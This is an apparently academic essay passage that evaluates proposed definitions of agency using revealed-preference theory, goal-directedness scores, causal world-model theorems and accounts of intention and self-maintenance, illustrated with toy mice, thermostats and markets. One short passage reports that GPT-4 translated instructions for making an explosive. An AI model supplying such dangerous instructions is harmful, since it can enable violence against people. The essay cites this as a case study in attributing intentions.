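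An electronic exchange comes closer to being an agent. Its software records every order, matches buyers with sellers by a rule, and carries out the trades. But the agent would then be the exchange, not the market, and its goal would be to match orders, which it could do equally well whether its customers spent 50% or 65% of their income on bread.

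## Does requiring adaptation toward one fixed utility repair the definition?

The bread market adapted when incomes changed, but it behaved as if it had new preferences. Natural selection favoured defectors even though that left the whole population worse off. One way to exclude such cases is to require that all of a system's responses serve the same goal.

This is the fixed-utility requirement. The tester first states which variables count as outcomes and which mechanism settings the test covers. A system meets the requirement if there is one utility function U over the outcomes such that, in every one of those settings,

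expected U under the system's policy ≥ (highest expected U that any policy could reach) − ε.

Here ε is the shortfall that the tester will tolerate. If ε is zero, the policy has to be optimal every time.

Kenton and colleagues already make a similar assumption, since their theorem covers only agents that play a best response under every set of mechanism interventions. The full test doesn't check this assumption, and the repair turns it into a requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent in much the same way, as a variable whose policy is a rational response to a given utility whatever the other mechanisms are.

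### Utilities that fit anything

Without further restrictions on the utility, every system meets the requirement. A constant utility, which gives every outcome the same score, makes every policy optimal. A utility that rewards a system for whatever it does in each setting makes that system's policy optimal. For example, the clockwork mouse maximises a utility that gives 1 for heading left when the dispenser's setting favours the left, and 1 for heading right when it favours the right.

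We can exclude the second kind of utility by requiring U to depend only on outcomes, not on the action or the setting. The only outcome in the mouse's world is whether it gets the cheese, so the mouse must prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care.

Ruling out a constant utility takes a separate condition. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two settings. But the clockwork mouse's policy does differ between settings, and every policy is optimal for a constant utility, so the toy would count as a non-trivial agent even though it has no preferences. The condition should apply to the best policies instead, so the test has to include two settings for which no single policy is good enough in both. A constant utility can't meet this condition, because every policy is good enough in every setting.

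A system that meets this stricter requirement must change its policy, so it also meets the adaptation criterion. The repair can therefore remove the criterion's false positives, but it can't correct false negatives such as the bound incumbent.

The requirement excludes seven-eighths of the possible tables for the mouse's sixteen worlds. There are 65,536 ways to fill in the table. In 4,096 of them, the mouse gets the cheese in all four worlds where the heading matters, and in another 4,096 it misses the cheese in all four. Only these tables fit a fixed utility, so a table filled in by coin tosses has a one in eight chance of fitting one. With ten variables in the chain, the heading matters in 1,024 worlds, and the chance drops to 2 in 2^1024.

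### When do a shopper's choices fit one utility?

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a shopper is maximising anything. Prices correspond to the mechanism, because they determine what each way of spending money will buy. The data are a finite list of the prices the shopper faced and the basket bought at those prices each time. Economists exclude the constant utility by requiring that, for every basket, there is a very similar one the shopper would prefer.

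The economist Sydney Afriat published the answer in 1967. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) states that the purchases are consistent with maximising a utility if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal that they consider A at least as good as B. If B was cheaper, they reveal that they consider A better, because they could have bought something slightly better than B with the money left over. The axiom forbids a chain of purchases from ranking A at least as high as B when another purchase shows that B is better than A.

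To find a suitable utility, one looks for a number u for each basket and a positive number λ for each set of prices, such that for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

If the axiom holds, such numbers exist, and one can use them to build a utility in which each extra unit of a good is never more valuable to the shopper than the one before. According to the survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), assuming this shape therefore adds nothing that such data could contradict. So even when one utility fits a shopper's purchases, others with different shapes may fit them too.

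The bread market's switch from 50 loaves and 50 other goods to 65 and 35 doesn't violate the axiom by itself. Both baskets cost $100 at the same prices, and a shopper who found loaves and other goods equally useful might buy either. But suppose the price of bread then falls to 80 cents and each consumer's income becomes $44. If their spending habits stay the same, together they buy 55 loaves and 44 other goods.

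| Price of a loaf | Cost of 65 loaves and 35 other goods | Cost of 55 loaves and 44 other goods | What the market bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100 | $99 | 65 and 35 |
| $0.80 | $87 | $88 | 55 and 44 |

The market bought each basket when it cost more than the other, so the purchases imply that each is better than the other. No single utility fits both purchases, even though each consumer's tastes are fixed.

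But the contradiction is small. Afriat later proposed an efficiency index that measures such contradictions by how far the budgets must shrink to remove them. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and this market scores 0.99. A more extreme change produces a larger contradiction. Suppose the first consumer has all the income, $100, and buys 80 loaves and 20 other goods at $1 each. Later the second consumer has all the income, $50, bread costs 25 cents, and the market buys 40 loaves and 40 other goods. The index is then 0.80. A tester who tolerated a shortfall of 5% would pass the market after the first change but not after the second.

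Some tolerance is necessary because people aren't perfectly consistent either. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this in a large experiment in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided tokens between two accounts by choosing a point on a randomly drawn budget line. Consistency varied markedly within and between social groups. A person one standard deviation more consistent than another had 15–19% more household wealth on average. In a 2011 version, Choi and colleagues reported that people with high incomes or more education were more consistent than others, men more than women, and younger people more than older people.

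Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a measure of the quality of people's decisions, which seems right. If agency required consistency, any strict cut-off would exclude more people with little education than people with a lot, which is absurd. A very lenient cut-off would avoid this, but many markets would also meet it.

The general requirement also covers more than consumer choices. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) extended Afriat's theorem to choices between lotteries and between payments at different times.

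### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A score avoids the need for a cut-off. MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a certain utility than by guessing at random.

They first build a set of model policies for the utility. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This allows for agents of every level of skill. When there is only one decision, such a model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). The larger β is, the more strongly the utility guides the choice. The score is then

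MEG = the highest average, over these models, of log P(action) − log(1/n),

where P(action) is the probability that the model gave to the action the system took, n is the number of available actions, and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and heads for it 80% of the time. It gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model has β = log 2 and also heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

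A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

A test of the fixed-utility requirement has to distinguish success from failure. Consider a device that always heads for the cheese, even after the tester makes the ice carry it to the opposite square. It gets the cheese every time on normal ice and never on reversed ice, yet its MEG score is 0.69 in both cases when β is fitted separately to each. If a single β has to cover both cases, weighted equally, the best fit is β = 0 and the score falls to zero. A mouse that changed direction on reversed ice would still score 0.69. MEG can therefore test for a fixed utility only if the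 tester fits one utility and one β to all the settings together.

MacDermott and colleagues didn't do this. They also point out that MEG describes a system's behaviour only in the situations it actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so end up in different places. They propose computing the score after interventions like those in the full test, which might separate real goals from ones that only happened to predict behaviour.

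Their experiments in a simulated world called CliffWorld show why this is needed. The agent starts at one end of the top row of a 4 × 10 grid and has to reach the other end without entering the cliff squares in between. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. It gets a reward of 10 in a goal square, −10 in a cliff square, and −1 everywhere else.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored the best policy each time. For the true reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They also searched for the utility that best predicted the behaviour, and its score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did, and an observer who never moved the goal squares would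 identify the wrong goal.

(With one goal square, the utility from the search scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8. A perfect search should not have done noticeably worse than the true reward, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that theirs gives only a lower bound.)

They also made the agent act at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the search found a utility that scored 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The true reward's score probably fell so sharply because, in the models, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, but this agent was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

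MEG also can't reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action can affect a goal only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the goal. An agent trying to affect next week's state, which it can do only through tomorrow's, will therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's state. Requiring adaptation toward one fixed utility can separate ends from means, because the tester can change how they are connected. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that heads right may want the cheese or the right-hand square. If the tester moves the cheese and the mouse follows it, only a utility for cheese fits.

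### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed an earlier score, which also compares predictions. An observer gives equal initial probability to two hypotheses. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. After watching the system, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)].

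They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability of the behaviour under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

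| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

This method rules out utilities that fit any behavior by limiting the agent to four possible goals. The general version by Orseau and colleagues instead gives a lower initial probability to utilities that take longer to describe. A utility that listed everything a system did would then have no advantage over a device description with the same list.

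The main difference from the fixed-utility requirement is that the observer doesn't change the environment, so a system can count as an agent even if its policy never changes. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It is a fixed function with a huge number of weights, but one can describe it very simply as wanting to win. They put the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Under the fixed-utility requirement, AlphaGo's network would fail if the tester reversed the rules so that the usual loser won, because it would keep playing to win by the old rules.

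### Does the goal belong to the system or the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no score of this kind can be objective. Several of its examples change the mouse's world. If there is no cheese, wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as anything else it could do. If the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that doesn't care.

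MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every policy achieves it. But a tie at zero means only that this setting provides no evidence about the goal. The tester can get evidence by putting cheese on one side only, which is why the fixed-utility requirement uses many settings.

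Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want cheese, that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. The tester can swap the piece or feed the mouse beforehand to tell these goals apart, but one can always describe the goal more finely than the tests so far can distinguish.

A defender could reply that the requirement is only that some utility fits, not a particular one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this distinction about MEG, noting that a good fit doesn't show that a particular objective is the system's own. But the reply works only if the tester fixes the list of outcomes in advance. Suppose a mouse seeks cheese in the morning and avoids it in the afternoon. No utility over cheese alone fits, but one over "cheese in the morning" and "cheese in the afternoon" does. If the tester may add such details after every failure, the outcomes will eventually include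 which setting is in force, and the requirement will again exclude nothing.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that smell the same cheese and respond to each other's choices. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams cover a single agent, and the methods for several agents need calculation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for computing a score, but less serious for a definition, which can hold the second mouse's policy fixed while testing the first.

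A system's goal may be hard to find even by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though such a small experiment can't show that reading a goal from weights is impossible.

They conclude that these measures describe the fit between a model and a system rather than a property of the system, though they accept that the measures may still be useful in practice. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they follow Dennett in attributing goals where doing so helps prediction, and they say that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. But once two observers agree on the outcomes, the settings and the tolerated shortfall, whether one utility fits is not a matter of opinion.

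### The earlier cases

The table applies the requirement to the main cases so far, with outcomes that suit each one and little or no tolerated shortfall.

| Case | Does one utility fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | A wider pipe needs a bigger rock, but the rock stays the same |
| Clockwork mouse | Only if the ice stays normal | On reversed ice, it heads the wrong way |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | It still turns on a heater that cools the room |
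| Room controller | Yes, if the heater always heats | It finds the power that brings the room to 20°C |
| Nussbaum's controller | Yes | It removes the error whichever way its push works |
| Light | No | Its path ignores a delay added at the destination |
| Frozen two-row table | No | It misses the cheese on reversed ice |
| Sixteen-entry table | Yes | It gets the cheese whenever its heading matters |
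| Bound incumbent | No | It starts a price war whatever the war would cost |
| Honest witness | No | The witness values an act, not an outcome |
| Short-sighted agent | Yes | It maximises the immediate payment |
| Habitual rat | Over many rewarded rounds | In a short test without food, it presses for food it doesn't want |
| Natural selection | In simple cases | In the prisoner's dilemma, average offspring fall from nearly 3 towards 1 |
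| Bread market | If income shares stay fixed | Its apparent taste changes when they shift |
| Person whose values change | No | No single utility fits the choices before and after |

The repair excludes natural selection and markets in the cases that made them look least like agents. But it still counts the sixteen-entry table and both controllers as agents, because each consistently brings about one result. Anyone who considered the table and controllers false positives because they don't understand what they are doing will still think so.

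The requirement also admits some systems that the full test excludes. Once the tester has disconnected the room controller's heater, every power setting is equally good, so responding to the cold can't be a mistake. For the same reason, the requirement admits the live mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese after its steering has stopped working. Requiring a system to pass both tests would exclude the live mouse along with the controller.

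The altered sixteen-entry table passes the full test even though it misses the cheese in one of its four important worlds. The fixed-utility requirement excludes that table if the tolerated shortfall is small.

Groups can also meet this requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if one leaves the critic out of the model, the actor-critic program acts as a single agent that maximises the reward, even though neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility. So the requirement doesn't exclude markets merely because they have parts.

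### People whose values change

Kenton and colleagues describe humans as perhaps the most prototypical agents, and people's values change. A student who cares mostly about money may later care mostly about her children. Someone may become a vegetarian after visiting a slaughterhouse. Both act for reasons before and after the change, but there may be no single utility over the original outcomes that fits both periods. Similarly, Ulysses wants to stay on the ship before he hears the Sirens and wants to leave it while they sing. He foresees this change and plans for it, which makes him look more like an agent.

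A defender could say that such people have only learned something. Perhaps the new vegetarian always wanted to avoid causing suffering and has just discovered what meat involves. If so, a utility over suffering fits the choices before and after, and the change resembles the mouse's response to news about the ice. This explanation is plausible for many changes of mind, but the student who became a parent may not have discovered a better way to get what she already wanted. One could say that she always wanted whatever would make her life feel worthwhile. She would then meet the requirement, but the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because almost any choice would fit that utility.

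The requirement also can't distinguish her from a market. Suppose a single shopper spends 65% of $100 on bread, then comes to like it less and spends 50% of $88 on it when it costs 80 cents a loaf. This shopper buys the same two baskets as the bread market in the table of prices, and violates the axiom in the same way. Any test that uses only purchases as evidence and excludes the market must therefore exclude the shopper too.

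Requiring adaptation toward one fixed utility makes the definition of agency too narrow. It would exclude most people, because their values change at some point in their lives, while the false positives it removes are disputed cases. The requirement works better as a description of a particular kind of agent, one whose values stay the same during the test.

### Letting the utility change slowly

Perhaps the utility could change, as long as it didn't change too often. Orseau and colleagues allow for this in an example where the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching it. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device hypothesis predicts the path about a trillion times better than the agent hypothesis. If the observer allows a change of goal, the agent hypothesis does much better, scoring 30.3 against 64.5 on the scale used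 above, where lower is better.

Changes of goal have to be rare because each one counts against the agent hypothesis. The observer assumes that the chance of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1), so a change reduces support for the hypothesis by about log(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of possible goals. If the two possible goals are to reach the cheese and to avoid it, a change at round 50 reduces support by log 51 + log 2 = 4.6. Each round in which the mouse acts perfectly on its new goal adds 0.69 compared with guessing. The mouse therefore has to keep that goal for at least seven rounds to make up for the change, and a mouse that changed direction every round would gain no support.

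This handles the student's case well, since she might keep her new values for decades. It also avoids utilities that fit anything, because a utility that changed at every step would incur a large penalty.

But allowing the utility to change makes markets count as agents again. The distribution of income usually changes gradually, so a market's apparent preferences may be more stable than the values of someone who has a sudden religious conversion. A rule that allowed only slow changes would include the market and exclude the convert, while one that allowed rare but sudden changes would include both.

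One could instead require the changes to follow a stated rule. Jørgensen and colleagues do this in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They treat each country as one agent whose utility shifts in a predictable way when its citizens' preferences change. Compared with a forecast that ignores the changes, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when each country used the median vote, and by 95% when citizens had to pay for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9.3%.

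A rule of this kind fits the bread market exactly, because the share of spending that goes to bread depends only on how income is divided between the two consumers. It may fit people less well, since nobody can write a reliable rule for how having children will change someone's values.

So neither the speed of a change nor its predictability separates people from markets. The source of the change is a better candidate. The vegetarian thought about the slaughterhouse and revised a goal, whereas in the bread market nobody's goals changed and some people had more money. To use that difference, a definition has to include how a system arrives at its policy, as well as which policy it ends up with.

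## Would requiring learning, an internal model or degrees of agency do better?

The simplest rule about how a system arrives at its policy is that it must do so without anyone redesigning, retraining or breeding it. Tom Everitt has suggested calling systems "proper agents" if they are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A person is a proper agent because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably isn't quite one. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed and gave no formal condition.

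The idea is easy to add to the full test. The tester draws a boundary around the system as it is now and lets nobody outside alter it during the experiment. The thermostat, the rock in the pipe and the frozen table then fail, regardless of what their makers would have done. But this removes only the false positives that came from counting the makers as part of the system. The room controller, the sixteen-entry table and the finches of Daphne Major still pass, because the controller finds its new power level by itself, the table reads its card without help, and the finches evolved deeper beaks without anyone breeding them.

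It is also hard to say how much outside help a system can have in adapting and still count as an agent. Suppose a program needs retraining every night. If an engineer presses a button to start the retraining, the program depends on its makers, but if a timer starts it, the program adapts by itself. That difference seems too small to decide whether the program is an agent.

### Reasons that come from learning

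The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a more specific rule in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and in later essays, including one from 1999 on machines, plants and animals. When a thermostat turns on a heater, the drop in temperature explains why the heater came on just then, and the way somebody wired the thermostat explains why cold turns on the heater rather than ringing the doorbell. In an animal that has learned from experience, the animal's own past provides this second kind of explanation. Dretske thought that only then does the animal have reasons for what it does.

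Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions that such behaviour has to meet, using a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
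3. It learns this partly because of the correlation. Pecking pays off because the state usually occurs when there are pellets to eat.

For Dretske, being in that state then amounts to believing that there are red pellets ahead. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that this belief produces the behaviour only when the right motivational state (a desire) is also present.

These conditions exclude the thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season, but that internal state got its role from natural selection rather than from learning. The conditions exclude spinal reflexes for the same reason. But a rat that presses a lever out of habit can still have reasons for pressing it, because the rat's own learning connected the lever with pressing.

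Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning has to establish the connection when evolution or design could establish the same one. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to reply that plants and simple devices would otherwise be agents. He suggests that agents also need some independence from the information that went into their initial form, and accepts that this requirement needs further defence.

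Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions admit too many systems. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it guesses the category of an image, receives the correct label and adjusts itself. It develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and makes it answer "panda". The pattern comes to produce that answer because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it isn't pursuing any goal.

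Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system has to produce some of its outputs because they change what it meets next, and so help it do well over a whole episode. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, works this way. It keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value, and after each step moves that estimate towards

reward + discount factor × (best estimate in the next situation).

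Suppose a program gets no reward for pressing a lever, but the lever opens a door, and walking through the door leads to food with a reward of 10. Its estimates of the value of each action start at zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap between an estimate and its target. On the first trip, the door's estimate rises to 5 and the lever's stays at zero. On the second trip, the lever's estimate moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5, reaching 2.25, although pressing the lever has never itself been rewarded. AlexNet couldn't learn this, because its answer to one image doesn't affect which image it receives next.

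The new condition excludes some of the simplest learners. Butlin says programs for choosing among the arms of a gambling machine aren't generally agents, since playing one arm doesn't change the situation. Kenton and colleagues count such a program as an agent. The mouse in their example faces the same kind of choice, because the tester puts it back in the middle square after every round. Butlin also excludes a program that starts with a correct model of its environment and works out the best plan, because it hasn't learned anything.

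A rule about history can also separate two systems that behave identically. If engineers train one program by reinforcement learning and train a second to copy it from examples, Butlin counts only the first as an agent. A perfect replica of a living adult that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't immediately be an agent either. Butlin accepts this result, but it is a serious drawback, because the replica would answer questions, make plans and change them when they failed.

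The rule excludes a hand-written lookup table, but Nussbaum's controller is harder to exclude. Its reading correlates with the error, it settles on pushing in the right direction because of that correlation, and each push affects the next reading. It seems to meet Dretske's conditions, and arguably Butlin's, unless learning means more than settling on a response that works. Natural selection raises the same question about what counts as learning, since a population's traits can change according to the same equation as a simple learner's choices.

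### What a robust policy encodes

Perhaps a system should count as an agent only if it represents the consequences of its actions. A theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) suggests that any system that adapts well enough already does.

The theorem concerns a system that learns which change the tester has made and must respond without further training. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the policy it chooses. If its regret is zero for every change in a large class, one can reconstruct from its choices the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility, including those it can't observe. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

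For example, a mouse on dry ground can go left or right and always gets where it is heading. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The tester, who doesn't know q, announces that the cheese will be put on the left with probability m and will otherwise go wherever it normally would. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q. As the tester raises m, a mouse that always makes the best choice goes right until this probability falls below one half, so it switches to the left at m = 1 − 1/(2q), or about 0.44. The tester observes where the mouse switches and uses that value of m to calculate q = 0.9.

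If the mouse's chance of success can be up to 0.1 short of the best possible, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.39 and m = 0.50, and the tester's estimate of q may be anything from 0.82 to 1. The tester can also use the switching point to find causes. If turning on a lamp that the mouse can't see changes the switching point, the lamp affects where the cheese goes. The switching point stays the same when the tester turns on a lamp that normally just lights up in response to the cheese.

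The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the best policy depends on the environment, which is reasonable. The second is that the action can affect the utility only directly, not through anything else in the environment. This excludes the mouse on the ice, whose heading matters only through the square it reaches, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that introduced the definition. Richens and Everitt use the second assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and they expect that they can drop it. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

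The proposed repair has a harder limit because the theorem covers only systems that can respond without retraining. The room controller needs several minutes of wrong temperatures to find its new setting, and the finch population adapted only after many birds had died. Such systems can get their information about the new environment from experience after the change. A rule that required an immediate response would exclude both the controller and natural selection, but it would also exclude any animal that learns only by trial and error, including the mouse that Kenton and colleagues allow to practise.

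### Does a table contain a model?

A large table can satisfy the theorem. Suppose a device uses a table with 101 rows, one for each whole percentage that m could take, with "right" in the rows up to 44% and "left" in the rows from 45% onwards. Anyone who reads the table can calculate that q is between 0.893 and 0.909, but the device never calculates anything. Richens and Everitt describe a low-regret policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which is also true of a policy stored in a table.

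The sixteen-entry table is different because its card contains the complete rules of the world it is about to enter, so the table doesn't need to contain any information about what the world is normally like. The theorem therefore can't show that the table has a model, even apart from the assumption about intermediate variables.

To exclude tables, we would have to require that the system uses its model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment that tested for this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found internal activity that represented the state of the board. When they altered this activity, the language model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when such a board couldn't have come up in training. The full test can't provide this kind of evidence, because it changes only the environment and never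 the inside of the system.

But we still have to decide what counts as a model. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem technically shows only that at least one of the best possible controllers responds to the system's state by a fixed rule. The room controller contains only a running total, which settles at a different level for each heater. If that total counts as a model of the heater, requiring a model excludes very little.

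Miehling and colleagues include a model in their definition of "functional agency", which has three conditions. The system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance. They treat each condition as a matter of degree:

| System | How it chooses actions | What it represents | How it adapts |
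|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Robotic gripper | Estimates where the object is | How its force and movement affect the object | Updates its grasp after success or failure |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Responds to context |
| Person | Uses beliefs and general knowledge | What would have happened otherwise | Reflects and changes strategy |

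The thermostat generates actions but fails the other two conditions. The room controller would presumably fail only the second. Miehling and colleagues say that the thermostat's model is only implicit in its design, and one could exclude the sixteen-entry table on the same ground. Yet they rank the language model above the thermostat because it has a correlation between prompts and responses, which isn't obviously a representation of what a response will bring about. The definition gives no rule for telling an implicit model from a real one, and the disputed cases depend on that difference.

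### Intending an outcome

Another approach is to ask which consequences a system intends. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good, as long as it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

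The full definition depends on what the agent believes. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend this death, although he wanted his uncle dead.

A definition that refers to beliefs might exclude the lookup table, but the tester would first have to find out whether the table has any. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour, in which the tester fixes an outcome at the value it would have had anyway and sees whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses a best policy and chooses one policy over another only when the first is strictly better. These assumptions closely resemble those about best responses and ties in Kenton and colleagues' theorem,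 and they leave out similar cases. If Alice kept watering plants that were sure to grow anyway, because watering was no trouble, the behavioural test wouldn't show that she had ever watered them to make them grow.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to anything that adapts. For example, if the tester keeps the room at 20°C from the start, the room controller's power stays at zero instead of rising to 5 units. Under this version, the controller therefore intends the room to be at 20°C, although it failed the disconnection check.

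The behavioural version can also identify the wrong intention. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. It probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, but the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge. The salmon caused a similar problem when it distracted the cat from the mouse.

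### Goals of one's own

None of these repairs requires a system's goal to come from the system itself. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency is autonomy in means, not in ends. The philosophers and cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a more demanding account in *Defining Agency* (2009). *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents it as four conditions: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers its interactions in light of them. A bird flapping its wings meets the second condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not.

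López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that accounts of this kind are still too permissive if they require only stability and recovery from disturbance. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show some stability, but the norms that govern them have different sources. On their theory of biological agency, a system must rebuild the parts that keep it going and tend towards conditions in which it can survive. It becomes an agent when something it has produced and maintains also lets it adjust its behaviour to possible futures before they arrive. A thermostat is not an agent on this theory because someone else decided what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success.

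One proposed test for self-maintenance is to interrupt a part and check whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way around it. A thermostat with a broken sensor stays broken, whereas a living cell constantly replaces its own components. The test excludes the controllers, the lookup tables and the ray of light. A population of finches replaces its dead members, but it doesn't prepare for droughts, so it fails the condition about possible futures.

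The requirement also excludes machines that seem much more like agents than a cell does. A rescue robot might search a building for survivors, find another route when a staircase is blocked and call for help when it can't lift a beam. By this standard, it isn't an agent if engineers set its goal and replace its worn parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson can accept this because their theory is mainly about living things, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a definition that also covers machines.

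People cause trouble too. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest an index of how far a system maintains its own means of sensing and acting:

index = (total weight of the relevant parts that work and that the system maintains itself) / (total weight of all the relevant parts).

The weights reflect how much each part matters for survival. If a woman's pacemaker has a weight of 0.2 and her body maintains everything else, her index is 0.8, but she is no less an agent than before the operation. This suggests that a person can become less self-maintaining without becoming less able to act for reasons. It doesn't refute López-Díaz and Gershenson, who treat the index as provisional and say that no single measure is enough.

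Goals can also conflict with survival. Someone who dies to save a stranger has a goal, and it may be more fully their own than the wish to stay alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow the most flexible agents to revise their norms, but only in ways that preserve the agent's continuity. A theory that derives goals from self-maintenance needs a further explanation of why people sometimes give up their lives for a goal.

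### Agency in degrees

We could also stop asking for a yes-or-no verdict. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Four concern how many options it has, how much influence, how consistent its goals are across decisions, and whether it tries to preserve itself. The other four concern adaptation:

- Speed is how soon the system responds, which the tester can measure by making changes that last for different lengths of time.
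- Effectiveness is how well it does after a change, for example as measured by regret.
- Robustness is the range of changes in the environment that it copes with.
- Retargetability is the range of new goals that it can take on.

The first three of these give a mixed picture of the earlier cases:

| System | Speed | Effectiveness | Range of changes it copes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room controller | Minutes | Removes the error | Stronger or weaker heaters, but not one that cools |
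| Sixteen-entry table | Immediate | Perfect | Sixteen worlds |
| Finch population | Generations | Depends on what the birds inherit | Many changes that affect survival or breeding |
| Habitual rat | Many rewarded presses | Good in the end | Changes that it meets at the lever |
| Bound incumbent | Never | None | None |

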